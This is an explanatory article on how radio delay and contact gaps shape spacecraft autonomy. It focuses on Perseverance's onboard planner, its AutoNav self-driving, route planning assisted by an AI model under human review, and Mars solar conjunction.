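# Space missions where communication delay forces greater onboard autonomy

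## Signal delay, contact gaps and who decides

Onboard autonomy in spaceflight is the ability of a spacecraft, a rover or a crew to make decisions and act on them without waiting for people on Earth. Controllers of a space station in low Earth orbit can send one command, watch its effect and then send the next. This becomes impractical farther from Earth. Radio signals, which travel at the speed of light, take minutes to reach Mars and more than an hour to reach Saturn, and a distant spacecraft may have no link to Earth for much of the day.

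Mission designers therefore divide decisions between Earth and the vehicle. A vehicle's onboard authority covers the decisions that it or its crew may make and carry out without prior approval from Earth. Other steps stay ground-in-the-loop, meaning that people on Earth review what happened before the spacecraft takes its next important step. The division depends partly on how much people trust the system they have built, and partly on whether signal delay and contact gaps leave enough time for Earth to respond.

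### How long Earth takes to answer

The one-way light time is the distance to the spacecraft divided by the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometers per second. Arlot's *The distances from the planets to the Earth* lists the smallest and largest distance to each planet. The Moon's distance varies much less, and Royal Museums Greenwich's *How far away is the Moon from the Earth?* gives its average as 384,400 kilometers.

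| Destination | Distance from Earth (million km) | One-way light time |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.363 to 0.406 | 1.2 to 1.4 seconds |
| Venus | 39.8 to 259.7 | 2.2 to 14.4 minutes |
| Mars | 55.7 to 399.6 | 3.1 to 22.2 minutes |
| Jupiter | 592 to 966 | 32.9 to 53.7 minutes |
| Saturn | 1,204 to 1,652 | 67 to 92 minutes |

The moons of Jupiter and Saturn orbit close enough to their planets that the same figures serve for them.

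A signal has to travel both ways, and travel is only part of the delay. The loop time is the time from an event at the spacecraft to the arrival of Earth's response:

T = 2d/c + W + G

Here d is the distance, c the speed of light, W the total wait for contact and G the time people need to understand what happened, decide what to do and check their commands. The spacecraft can exchange signals with Earth only during contact windows, over a direct-to-Earth link or through a relay orbiter. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on how spacecraft should detect and handle failures, breaks down W and G. A reading may sit in storage for hours or days before its scheduled transmission. Ground computers then decode it, specialists discuss it, someone writes commands, someone else approves them, and the commands may wait again for a free antenna.

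On Mars, waiting for contact and preparing commands usually take much longer than the signal's travel time. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) examines how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed in 2012. The team normally sends Curiosity one set of commands each morning of the Martian day, or sol, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The rover returns most of its data through three to five relay passes later in the sol. Building and checking the next set of commands took 16 hours early in the mission, then 10, then 9.5.

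If something happens just after the morning command load arrives, the response comes the next morning at the earliest, so T is about 1,480 minutes. With Mars at its farthest, signal travel takes 44 of those minutes, or about 3 percent. The planning shift takes 9.5 hours, and the remaining 14 hours or so are spent waiting.

The loop can also lengthen when the rover's last useful data reach Earth late in the working day. The team then cannot finish a new plan in time without working through the night, so the response slips to the following sol. This limited seven of nine planning shifts during one campaign at the Pahrump Hills outcrop. G has been different for other rovers, though of the same order. *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* gives a turnaround of 18 hours or less for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. Kivrak, a student collaborator from the University of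 Florida, describes a planning day of about six hours for Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Nobody can shorten d, but more antennas and orbiters can shorten W, and practice and better software have already shortened G.

### Two tests

The time to criticality is how long a fault or hazard takes to do lasting harm after it starts. If the earliest correction from Earth would arrive later than that, the vehicle must respond itself.

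Whether operators on Earth can respond in time depends on what is at stake. NASA's handbook describes software that switches off a failing unit and leaves operators to restore it. The software has to act before permanent damage occurs, but operators may have plenty of time to restore the unit before the mission loses too many observations.

The other test compares T with the mission's length, L. Controllers can see a result and react to it at most about L/T times, because each decision that depends on the outcome of the last takes at least T. They can send a hundred commands at once, but then they can't use the result of the fourth to choose the fifth.

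Signals take at least 2 hours and 14 minutes to travel from Earth to Saturn and back. If a lander near Saturn had a ten-hour battery, its controllers would get four chances to react if they answered instantly over an unbroken link, but only one if they took six hours to plan each response. By contrast, JPL (2024) lists the Mars rover Opportunity's planned life as 90 sols and its actual life as 14 years. At one command load per sol, its team had roughly 5,000 chances to react, compared with the 90 it had planned on.

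A landing on Mars is the standard example of the speed test. NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* (2021) puts the time from the top of the atmosphere to the ground at about seven minutes. On landing day, a signal from the rover took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). Even if controllers had replied instantly, making W and G zero, T would have been 22 minutes and 44 seconds. News that the descent had begun reached Earth more than four minutes after the rover touched down, and a reply would have reached the rover almost 16 minutes after touchdown.

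Even when Mars is closest to Earth, controllers could respond too late to a hazard during landing. A signal's round trip then takes about 6 minutes and 11 seconds, so a reply to news of entry could in principle arrive just before the landing ended. But the time a particular hazard allows, h, can be far shorter than the whole descent. The system that worked out Perseverance's position above the ground had an operating life of 25 seconds, according to JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019).

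### Safe mode and slow missions

For many faults, designers can make h longer by giving the spacecraft a safe mode, in which it stops its normal work, keeps itself powered and warm, and waits for instructions from Earth. Mishkin, Lee and colleagues describe typical responses in *Integrated Human-Robotic Missions to the Moon and Mars*: a solar-powered craft turns its arrays toward the Sun, and a craft that has received no commands for a set time may turn its antenna toward Earth. The craft can then survive much longer with a fault that would otherwise have drained its battery within hours, which gives people time to diagnose the problem.

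A spacecraft cannot always safely stop and wait for instructions from Earth. Stopping during a landing, an entry into orbit or a comet flyby may lose the mission. NASA's handbook therefore distinguishes fail-safe designs, which protect the craft and leave recovery to operators, from fail-operational designs, which must restore full function and continue immediately.

With safe mode in place, a slow, long-lived mission does not need more autonomy by either test. An orbiter or a probe in cruise rarely meets anything unexpected, so controllers can prepare a command sequence well in advance, listing what the craft should do at set times or after set events. Mishkin and colleagues report that a single upload may contain tens of thousands of commands and run for weeks or months. Most hazards either develop slowly or trigger a protective response, and L/T is in the hundreds or thousands.

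Even a rover can often wait for instructions. In July 2023, a transmitter failed at one of the Earth stations that serve distant spacecraft, so a three-sol plan never reached Curiosity. The rover had nothing to do over the weekend and came to no harm (Free, 2023, *Planning Take Two*).

Delay reduces the work such missions can do. Gaines and colleagues examined three Curiosity campaigns covering 67 sols and estimated that the rover had enough spare energy and waking time for another 204 hours of activity. They thought its reliance on decisions from the ground was perhaps the largest drag on productivity. Lost productivity is a reason to give a rover more authority, but a weaker one than survival, because the mission can continue without that authority.

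### Four kinds of onboard authority

"Autonomy" covers several quite different powers, and a mission can grant one while withholding the others.

Protective reflexes are responses to trouble. If a temperature or voltage crosses a limit, the craft switches to a backup, shuts down a unit or enters safe mode. Engineers write the condition and the response in advance, so the software only has to detect the condition. A mission typically loses observing time after a false alarm.

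Closed-loop control of motion goes further. The vehicle repeatedly measures its position or speed, compares it with the intended value and corrects the difference. Perseverance's landing included an elaborate version called terrain-relative navigation, which finds a vehicle's position or motion by matching images of the ground with a map or with earlier images. According to JPL, a camera photographed the surface during the parachute descent, and the computer searched about one image a second for distinctive patterns of light and dark that also appeared on a stored map. It began with squares about 1,500 meters across and required five matches in an image. After three successful images, it moved to squares of 125 meters and required at least 20 matches. A second program then predicted the landing point, checked it against a map of hazards and, if necessary, picked a safer spot within reach.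 People had chosen the crater and prepared both maps before the landing.

In onboard scheduling, people choose the activities and the vehicle decides when to do them. Perseverance has done this since October 2023 with an onboard planner, software that times the requested activities using the state it measures. A poor schedule can waste energy or miss an observation, but the planner does not add activities of its own.

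The fourth kind is the choice of goals: which rock to sample, which measurement to drop when power runs short, whether to turn back after a strange reading. In the campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied, Curiosity's team made nearly all of these choices on Earth. Scientists used fresh images to pick the targets and the end point of each drive, and they sent the rover back to investigate unexpectedly high silica readings. Goal choice seems the hardest kind to test, because two geologists may disagree about which rock was worth the time, while engineers can measure whether a lander came down within its limits.

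### Necessity or trust

Does onboard authority expand because missions leave no alternative, or because systems have earned it?

Mishkin and colleagues describe a culture, shared by crewed and robotic programs, of wanting to control exactly what a spacecraft does and when. The cost of losing a mission has made that culture extremely conservative. When controllers in this culture let a spacecraft decide something, the most likely reason is that the round-trip signal delay forced them to. Mars missions broadly fit this explanation, since landers have had to control their own descents, while people on Earth have mostly chosen which rocks to study. The same reasoning applies to future landers on icy moons. Dalal and Nayar (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Surface Missions on Ocean Worlds*, expect these landers to need a high degree of autonomy because of long delays, blackouts, harsh surfaces and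 limited batteries.

The case for trust starts with the growing authority of Mars rovers, which signal delay cannot explain because the distance to Mars still varies over the same range. Perseverance worked for more than two and a half years before its planner took over scheduling, and *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, ties the planner's success to trust that operators gained through testing. In February 2026, after almost five years of operation, the rover began to determine its own location after a drive. Mapping experts had previously matched its panoramas with pictures from orbit, which could take a day or more, according to JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance’s Location*. The onboard version takes about two minutes, according to *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*.

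One fair argument that greater autonomy was necessary is that the missions became more demanding. Perseverance had to be more productive per sol, according to JPL's overview, and a control loop with Earth that was fast enough for one rover may be too slow for a rover with more to do. Whether autonomy is necessary therefore depends on the mission's goal, so it matters who set that goal and whether they could have set a lower one.

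Three kinds of evidence help to show whether controllers gave a vehicle authority out of necessity or trust. The first is whether the mission could have flown without that authority, perhaps at a safer site or with less science. The second is the testing or flight record that came before it. Granting authority on a thin record because there was no alternative points to necessity, while widening it in steps as good results came in points to trust. The third is the limits people kept. If they acted out of necessity, the vehicle should hold authority only while Earth is too slow to help, whereas if they acted out of trust, the limits should follow what engineers have tested and loosen as the record grows.

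Communication delay meant that Perseverance's descent had to be controlled on board, but it did not make terrain-relative navigation necessary, since Curiosity had landed without it at a gentler site. JPL put the odds of a successful landing in Jezero Crater at about 85 percent without the system and about 99 percent with it. Before launch, the team flew the vision system on a helicopter 17 times over Californian desert, simulating 659 landings. The software could move the landing point by at most 600 meters. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rover landed 5 meters from its target, against a requirement of 60. The choice of such a dangerous crater is easier to explain by the confidence engineers had built up in the system than by the delay.

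## Perseverance on Mars: from timed command sequences to an onboard planner

After landing, Perseverance could usually stop and wait for instructions from Earth. For its first two and a half years, it worked much as earlier Mars rovers had. People wrote a command sequence with set start times, and the rover carried it out unsupervised. On October 5, 2023, the mission began using an onboard planner to time this work. The rover also uses software called AutoNav to steer itself between points that people choose.

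### One planning cycle

A planning cycle begins when an orbiter relays the rover's latest images and status report to Earth. Scientists use them to choose targets and observations, and instrument engineers work out how to make each measurement. Other engineers, called rover planners, program the wheel and arm movements. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence*, which examines the Spirit and Opportunity teams, describes how rover planners worked from camera images and simulated the commands as they wrote them. They only learned many hours later what the real rover had done.

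The team has to fit its requests into the time, energy and data volume available each sol. Data needed to write the next plan has a tighter deadline, because it must reach Earth before the next planning shift begins. Curiosity sometimes has as little as four hours between receiving new commands and sending this data, according to *Mission Overview and Scientific Contributions from the Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover*. Drives normally take place in this window, because the team needs pictures of the new location to choose rocks there.

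People then check the finished plan and send it. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), an interview study of two Mars surface missions, describes a plan so detailed that the rover normally departs from it very little. Perseverance's designers aimed to finish the work on Earth in five hours, according to *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019).

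Parjan and Gaines describe a hierarchy of commands. A master sequence wakes the rover, shuts it down and starts other sequences at set times. Each of those sequences runs an activity, such as a drive, and may start further sequences. Operators decide the order of activities and plan the rover's naps and heating before they send anything. The master sequence cannot encode a rule such as "take the pictures once the drive has finished", so operators have to convert each such rule into a clock time.

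### What fixed start times cost

Operators on Earth do not know exactly how long a drive will take or how cold a motor will be when the rover needs it. An activity that runs longer than expected could overlap with the next one or drain the battery, so operators reserve more time and energy than they expect each activity to use.

The table shows a hypothetical morning with three activities. The plan reserves three and a half hours for them, but the rover ends up needing only two and a half.

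| Activity | Time reserved | Time needed | Start, timed sequence | Start, onboard planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 120 minutes | 85 minutes | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Pictures of the new location | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 12:00 | 11:25 |
| Spectrometer reading | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 12:30 | 11:45 |
| Sleep | | | 13:30 | 12:30 |

With the timed sequence, the rover is awake for 210 minutes and idle for 60 of them, or 29 percent. This is close to the average in the Curiosity campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied, where activities took 28 percent less time than planners had allotted.

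Idle time also uses energy, because the rover's battery loses charge whenever the rover is awake. Heaters add to the loss. If operators expect a cold morning, they schedule a long warm-up for the spectrometer, and if the morning is milder, the heaters keep the instrument warm until its scheduled start. A rover that ends several sols with a low battery may need a whole sol to recharge.

The timed sequence also works badly when an activity runs long. If the wheels slip and the drive needs 130 minutes, all three activities would still fit into the three and a half hours, but the sequence cannot start the pictures ten minutes later.

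### How the planner builds a schedule

Operators now send a plan file instead of the master sequence. For each activity, the file gives the period in which it may run, any activities that must finish before it starts and the resources it needs. It also sets battery limits. The software then uses the rover's measured state to schedule the activities, heating, naps and wake-ups.

A scheduler takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it looks for a time that satisfies the operators' conditions, keeps radio passes clear, and leaves enough power and heat, and places the activity there if it finds one. It never moves an activity it has already placed, which computer scientists call scheduling without backtracking.

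This method can miss a better schedule. For example, a high-priority 45-minute observation might be allowed to run at any time between 11:00 and 14:00, while a lower-priority 30-minute observation must fit between 11:00 and 11:45. If the scheduler starts the first at 11:00, it has no room for the second. Both would have fitted if the first had started at 11:30.

The developers accepted such losses because searching through more arrangements takes more computation. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, far slower than a modern phone, and the planner shares it with other flight software. Operators can also anticipate some of the clashes, since they know the order in which the scheduler will process their requests. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes Copilot, a scheduling program on Earth that uses the same core algorithm as the onboard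 version. The team intended to use its ground tools to predict how the rover would handle a plan and to reconstruct afterward what it had done.

The battery limits most schedules. For a period of length t in which power use stays steady, the charge changes as follows:

B₂ = B₁ + (g − u)t

B₁ and B₂ are the battery charge at the start and end of the period, g is the power from the rover's nuclear generator, and u is the power the rover uses. While the rover is awake, u exceeds g and the charge falls, so the rover takes naps during the sol. The scheduler has to keep the charge above a minimum throughout and leave enough at the end for the next plan. In the invented morning above, going to sleep an hour early saves the difference between the energy the rover uses in an hour awake and in an hour asleep.

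Heating complicates the calculation because motors and instruments must be warm enough before the rover uses them, and warming them takes longer and uses more energy early in the day, when Mars is colder. Two activities that use the same part of the rover can share one warm-up. To limit the number of possibilities, the planner divides the day into ten-minute intervals and treats the temperature as constant within each.

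*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports a scientific benefit of the onboard planner. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, has a minimum temperature for safe use and a narrower range in which it measures best. Under timed sequences, cautious heating often left it warmer than this range. The planner can start the heaters later on a mild day, or start the measurement sooner if the instrument warms up quickly.

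### When the schedule changes

A second program, the plan controller, starts the activities and makes small corrections. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If a motor is colder than expected, the controller extends the warm-up and delays the activity. If the delay is too long, it cancels that start, and the scheduler looks for another time within the limits operators set.

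The scheduler revises the whole timetable when a new plan takes effect, when the rover wakes, and when an activity fails, has to be abandoned, or ends much earlier or later than scheduled. It also runs about once an hour while the rover is awake. According to Chien's later talk, also titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), Perseverance revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day.

Each revision takes time to compute, so an activity due to start immediately might already be late when the new schedule is ready. The scheduler therefore places no new activity in the commit window, a short period after the revision begins. The controller handles any activity already due to start in that window.

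The planner's first release mostly saved energy for later sols, which helped only until the battery was full. The second release added optional activities, which operators list in advance and the rover carries out only if it has resources to spare. If a drive ends early, the rover can use the resources it saved for an extra observation on the same sol.

The planner schedules requested activities and determines which ones the rover drops when time or energy runs short. This is close to choosing goals, but the operators have already made most of that choice by setting priorities, which the planner applies to conditions they could not have known in advance.

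### Seven years from design to use

JPL began developing the planner in 2016, almost five years before Perseverance landed. Engineers had already used onboard planning software called CASPER on two Earth satellites, EO-1 and IPEX. But Perseverance cost billions of dollars, and its planner would control the wake-ups and heaters that the rover needs to survive.

The developers sometimes gave up performance to make the software easier to check. They worked out how its running time depended on the number of activities and proved that each calculation would finish. They replaced one numerical method for estimating warm-up times with a table, which always takes the same time to return an answer. They also left out a method for adjusting the commit window to suit each revision. It would have let the rover react sooner, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra software and testing.

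The formal test campaign began in October 2021, eight months into the rover's work on Mars. Testing was harder than for a timed sequence because the planner could carry out the same plan in many different ways. If each of 16 revisions in a sol could turn out in just two ways, one plan could unfold in 65,536 ways. The testers couldn't cover them all, so they concentrated on individual functions, such as keeping a motor warm or making sure that pictures followed a drive.

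Parjan and Gaines report that the test campaign for the planner's first release verified 154 requirements through 32 sets of tests. Much of the testing used a software copy of the rover that could simulate a sol six times faster than real time. The team also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars into the new format to see how the planner handled them. Heating caused several of the main problems the team had to fix, partly because a warm-up can continue while the rover is asleep.

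The team then tested the planner on a nearly identical rover on Earth in July and November 2022. Scientists practiced with the new system in weekly sessions from February to May 2023. Between May and July, the team ran three short trials of the planner's basic functions on Perseverance itself. They called these trials "toe-dips" and returned to timed sequences after each one. They held a final rehearsal on the Earth rover in August. By the time regular use began in October, more than 150 staff had completed a seven-session course with over ten hours of material.

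This record fits the pattern of operators giving software more authority as they come to trust it. The team had a working alternative throughout, gave the planner control for short periods first, and added optional activities only after the planner had run the rover for months.

### Results since October 2023

By September 25, 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien's 2025 talk. It had gone through 10,688 scheduling cycles and executed 11,864 activities that people had requested. During those sols the rover drove 17.4 kilometers, took more than 105,000 images and collected eight rock cores. By December 2025, the totals had passed 400 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 activities, according to Chien's 2026 talk.

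The planner has been reliable. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced the team back to timed sequences. The team has returned to them only for solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact.

A rover on timed sequences would also have driven and drilled during those two years, so the totals don't measure the planner's benefit. Chien offers a better indication in an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319 in November 2024. The rover carried out 96 percent of its optional activities, which added about 7.7 percent to the work operators had scheduled outright. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported that the planner had raised science productivity by more than 10 percent.

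Both figures depend on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done without the planner, because no second rover covered the same ground using timed sequences. Chien also helps lead the JPL group behind the software. A gain of about a tenth is still plausible, given the 28 percent that Curiosity left unused. The planner could hardly recover all of that, since some observations must happen at a certain time of day and others must wait for a radio pass.

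Chien thinks the planner contributes more by shortening the time between the mission's results. When the rover finishes a plan with more charge, the team can skip a sol of recharging and go straight to the next step. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also reports a significant drop in idle time.

Perseverance was operating under the onboard planner in July 2024, when it drilled a core from a rock called Cheyava Falls. The core may preserve evidence of ancient microbial life. The drilling was part of a plan covering sols 1214 to 1216, and the rover also took the supporting measurements on earlier sols under the planner. Scientists had chosen the rock, and the rover could also have drilled it using a timed sequence, though perhaps on a later sol.

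This case therefore helps separate the need for autonomy from trust in it. Sojourner, Spirit, Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance itself had all explored Mars on timed sequences. Signal delay meant that nobody could step in when a drive ended early, so the spare time built into the sequence was wasted, but the mission was still possible. JPL spent seven years on software whose main benefit was more science from the same rover. If the gain stays near 10 percent until the end of 2028, when the current mission extension runs out, the planner will have added roughly half a year of work.

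The planner also needs regular requests from Earth and a way to return the results. On October 30, 2026, the rover's main computer stopped receiving a regular signal from the radio that talks to relay orbiters, and fault protection put the rover into safe mode (David, 2026, *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity’s Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*). This onboard response needed no help from Earth, but people had to diagnose the fault. The backup radio was producing only about half its expected power, so engineers shut down both radios while they looked for the cause. Perseverance could still exchange data over its much slower direct-to-Earth link, but it made no new science observations. As of November 20, the team hoped to resume science by the end of the month (Wall, 2026, *Trouble at Mars*).

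### AutoNav

The onboard planner decides when a drive starts, and AutoNav handles much of the steering. Rover planners on Earth choose waypoints and mark areas the rover must avoid. While driving, Perseverance photographs the ground with pairs of cameras, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course to the next waypoint. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) compares the 600,000 points the rover processes each time it images the ground with the 20 that Sojourner measured in 1997.

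The rover also has to track how far it has moved, because its wheels can slip. It estimates its motion through visual odometry, which compares successive images of the ground and uses no map. Perseverance has used this method for more than 99 percent of its driving.

According to JPL, Perseverance has covered more than 90 percent of its distance with AutoNav evaluating the terrain, against about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity. The rover had less freedom than the first figure might suggest. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, break down the distance driven up to December 11, 2025, by driving mode:

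| Mode | What the rover may do | Share of distance | Longest distance in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steer around hazards it detects and areas that people marked | 75.28% | 403 meters |
| Guarded | Follow the path from Earth and stop at an obstacle | 0.61% | 39 meters |
| Unguarded | Follow the path from Earth without acting on its hazard map | 23.42% | 93 meters |

So the rover was free to change its path over about three-quarters of the distance. The rest of the 90 percent probably comes mainly from drives on which it mapped the terrain but followed the path sent from Earth.

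AutoNav matters most on long drives. Rover planners can choose a safe path only across ground they can see clearly enough in existing images, and the longest unguarded distance in a sol was 93 meters. On June 19, 2025, Perseverance drove a record 411.7 meters in one sol, nearly all of it in the mode that avoids every hazard. The rover averaged about 93 meters an hour driving this way, compared with 82 when it followed a path from Earth.

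Maimone and colleagues credit the rover's second processor, which has extra hardware for analyzing images, and a strategy that allows long drives between sampling sites. On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometers for driving on another world. It took about five and a half years to drive that far, while Opportunity took almost 15. The rovers differed in many other ways, so AutoNav cannot account for the whole difference. Opportunity also used AutoNav on only a small share of its route, so self-driving made exploring Mars more productive but was not necessary for it.

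People still set the rover's driving limits and adjust those limits as they learn. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed a 75-meter stretch of ground so featureless that visual odometry repeatedly failed, which ended two drives early. For the third drive, rover planners switched off the usual response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 meters. They knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward, and the ground had proved firm. The failures continued for another 26 meters, and then the images improved.

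Small errors in visual odometry add up, so the rover's estimated position becomes less certain the farther it drives. Having people on Earth locate the rover takes a full communication cycle, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. The self-location software that the rover began using in February 2026 removes that wait and could allow drives of a kilometer or more in a single plan.

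The rover calculates its position on a fast commercial processor that JPL installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor's memory has no protection against radiation and has started to fail. The rover therefore repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two results agree to within about 10 centimeters. On February 2, the first attempt failed a memory check, the next two gave identical results, and the rover updated its position without help from Earth.

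### Two routes planned by an AI model on Earth

Rover planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 meters apart, according to Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim*. For drives on December 8 and 10, 2025, JPL had Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, place the waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these drives as the first for which AI created the route without input from human route planners.

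The model analyzed images from an orbiting camera and data on terrain slope. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a path in segments of about 10 meters. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* reports that the model reviewed and edited its own waypoints before converting the route into the rover's command language. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, made a few manual changes and sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and about 460 meters in total over the two days.

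These drives gave the rover no new onboard authority. The model ran on Earth, people reviewed its work before sending anything to Mars, and the rover received waypoints just as it would have from a human planner. Perseverance steered between the waypoints with AutoNav, as it had for years. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that someone still has to plan the route because AutoNav has only the view from the rover's position, which does not extend far ahead.

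The model took over work counted in G, the time people need to understand the situation and prepare commands. Engineers estimate that the method could halve route-planning time, according to R&D World. It would not change the signal delay, which was then about 20 minutes each way over 362 million kilometers, or the rover's wait for its next contact window. Faster route planning would shorten the loop only if the team finished in time for an earlier window. Otherwise, it would give the planners time to prepare longer drives or more of them.

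## Mars communications: solar conjunction and relay orbiters

Perseverance normally waits hours for its next contact window. About every 26 months, the wait for new commands grows to two weeks or more because of solar conjunction, when Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. At other times, much of the wait depends on how often a relay orbiter passes over the rover. Adding orbiters can shorten the wait, which gives mission designers an alternative to making the rover more autonomous.

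### How the Sun interferes with commands

NASA stops sending commands to Mars around conjunction because the Sun's plasma can corrupt them. The Sun's outer atmosphere constantly sheds this plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Free electrons change the speed of a radio wave, and because the plasma is turbulent, the number of electrons in the signal's path keeps changing. The wave therefore arrives with fluctuating strength and timing. Spacecraft radios commonly encode ones and zeros as small shifts in the wave's timing, so a receiver may misread some of them.

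Solar interference starts well before Mars reaches the edge of the Sun in the sky. During the June 2015 conjunction, according to NASA JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June Due to Sun*, operators paused commands on the days when Mars and the Sun were within two degrees of each other in the sky. They also restricted commands for some days before and after, for example by using lower data rates or sending commands only in an emergency.

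Solar conjunction occurs about every 780 days, the time Earth takes to gain a full lap on Mars at an average of 0.46 degrees a day. Around conjunction, Mars moves past the Sun in Earth's sky at about 0.28 degrees a day, so it takes about 14 days to go from two degrees on one side to two degrees on the other. Crossing behind the Sun's disk, which is about half a degree wide, takes about two days. At many conjunctions Mars passes slightly above or below the disk, but its signal still has to cross the plasma around the Sun.

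During solar conjunction, a corrupted command is worse than a missing one. If no command arrives, the spacecraft carries on with a plan that people have already checked, but a corrupted command could make it do something nobody has checked, when people may be unable to see the result or undo it. NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, published before the 2023 conjunction, warns of "unexpected behaviors."

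A command might tell a heater to run for 20 minutes. In binary, 20 is 00010100, and a single wrong digit can turn it into 01010100, which is 84. To catch such errors, spacecraft look for extra check digits in each message and reject messages that fail the check. This catches most errors, but rejecting a message can also cause trouble, since the command to switch a heater on might get through while the command to switch it off does not.

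Errors in data sent to Earth do less harm, because people can discard a garbled picture and ask for it again. Mars spacecraft therefore keep transmitting while commands are paused. In 2023, NASA expected to receive health updates throughout, except on the two days when Mars was fully behind the Sun's disk. During the 2021 conjunction, the orbiters kept relaying limited data from the surface, but the spacecraft stored most of the data to send later, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet*.

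### The pause of January 2026

The most recent conjunction interrupted contact from late December 2025 to mid-January 2026, with the closest alignment around January 9, according to The Indian Panorama's *Mars is back from blackout* (2026). That article describes a two-week blackout, while Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026) reports that three weeks passed before the first new images arrived from both rovers. Curiosity took its image on January 20, but Perseverance's was from January 15 and had waited on Mars for at least five days.

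Both rovers came out of the pause with data they had collected while the Sun was in the way. They gather such data by following instructions that people send before the pause. The tasks NASA announced for the previous conjunction, when it sent no commands from November 11 to 25, 2023, illustrate how little it asks of them:

| Spacecraft | Work during the 2023 pause |
|---|---|
| Perseverance and Curiosity | Stay parked; monitor weather, radiation and changes on the surface |
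| Ingenuity helicopter | Stay on the ground; photograph moving sand |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and Mars Odyssey | Continue imaging the surface |
| MAVEN orbiter | Measure how the atmosphere interacts with the Sun |

Universe Today reported that most of the major instruments would be inactive. The remaining tasks are ones a rover can do without correction from Earth. In 2021, for instance, NASA had Curiosity take weather and radiation readings and look for dust devils with its cameras. By January 2026, Ingenuity was no longer flying and NASA had lost contact with MAVEN.

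The communication pause during solar conjunction delays a response far more than distance does. If something goes wrong at the start of a 14-day pause, the response takes at least 20,160 minutes. Signal travel accounts for about 40 of those minutes, or 0.2 percent.

Any fault that could do lasting harm within two weeks therefore needs an automatic response prepared in advance. Parking the rover prevents many such faults. A moving rover could stop in soft sand, or on a slope where its antenna points the wrong way, and a moving arm could jam with an instrument against a rock. In 2015, NASA ruled out driving and arm movements for the whole period. If a parked rover enters safe mode on the second day, it may have to stay in that mode until the pause ends, but it loses only the limited observations it would have made.

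Removing risk in this way takes a lot of work on Earth. Teams spent weeks preparing for the 2017 pause, according to NASA JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun*, and the rover teams looked for places where Curiosity and Opportunity could stay productive without driving. In 2023, preparing task lists took months. Teams also reuse approaches that have worked. Nagin Cox, who led Curiosity's planning for the 2015 conjunction, said the team followed its approach from two years earlier.

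### Why Perseverance went back to timed sequences

Between adopting the onboard planner and September 2025, Perseverance's team returned to timed sequences only for solar conjunction. Chien does not explain why, but the dates and operating figures suggest a few possible reasons.

One is that the planner was new. The team began using it regularly on October 5, 2023, and only one conjunction took place between then and Chien's count. The command pause for that conjunction began on November 11, 2023, so the team's only return to timed sequences came about five weeks after it had stopped using them, while the planner was still on its first release. Perseverance had already come through the 2021 conjunction on timed sequences, and Curiosity had come through several.

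The length of the pause may also have mattered. The 384 plans in Chien's count covered 656 sols, an average of 1.7 sols each. A 14-day pause is between 13 and 14 sols, about eight times as long. At an average of 16 revisions a day, the planner would have revised the schedule more than 200 times before anyone could send a correction. The team had tested the planner thoroughly, but mostly for the short plans it uses in ordinary operations.

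The planner was also of little use to a parked rover. It saves time when a drive ends early and energy when a motor warms up faster than expected, but during conjunction the rover does not drive or move its arm. With only a few light tasks spread over two weeks, operators can leave generous gaps between them with almost no downside. Finishing early doesn't bring the next decision forward either, because no new commands can arrive until the pause ends. This seems the most convincing of the possible reasons, since it would apply however much the team trusted the software.

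During the two weeks of solar conjunction, Mars rover teams plan so little activity that the rover has almost nothing to decide. They can do this because a parked rover is safe and the rocks will still be there afterward. A contact gap forces people to hand over decisions only when the vehicle has work that cannot wait, so rovers do not receive their widest onboard authority during conjunction, despite the long silence.

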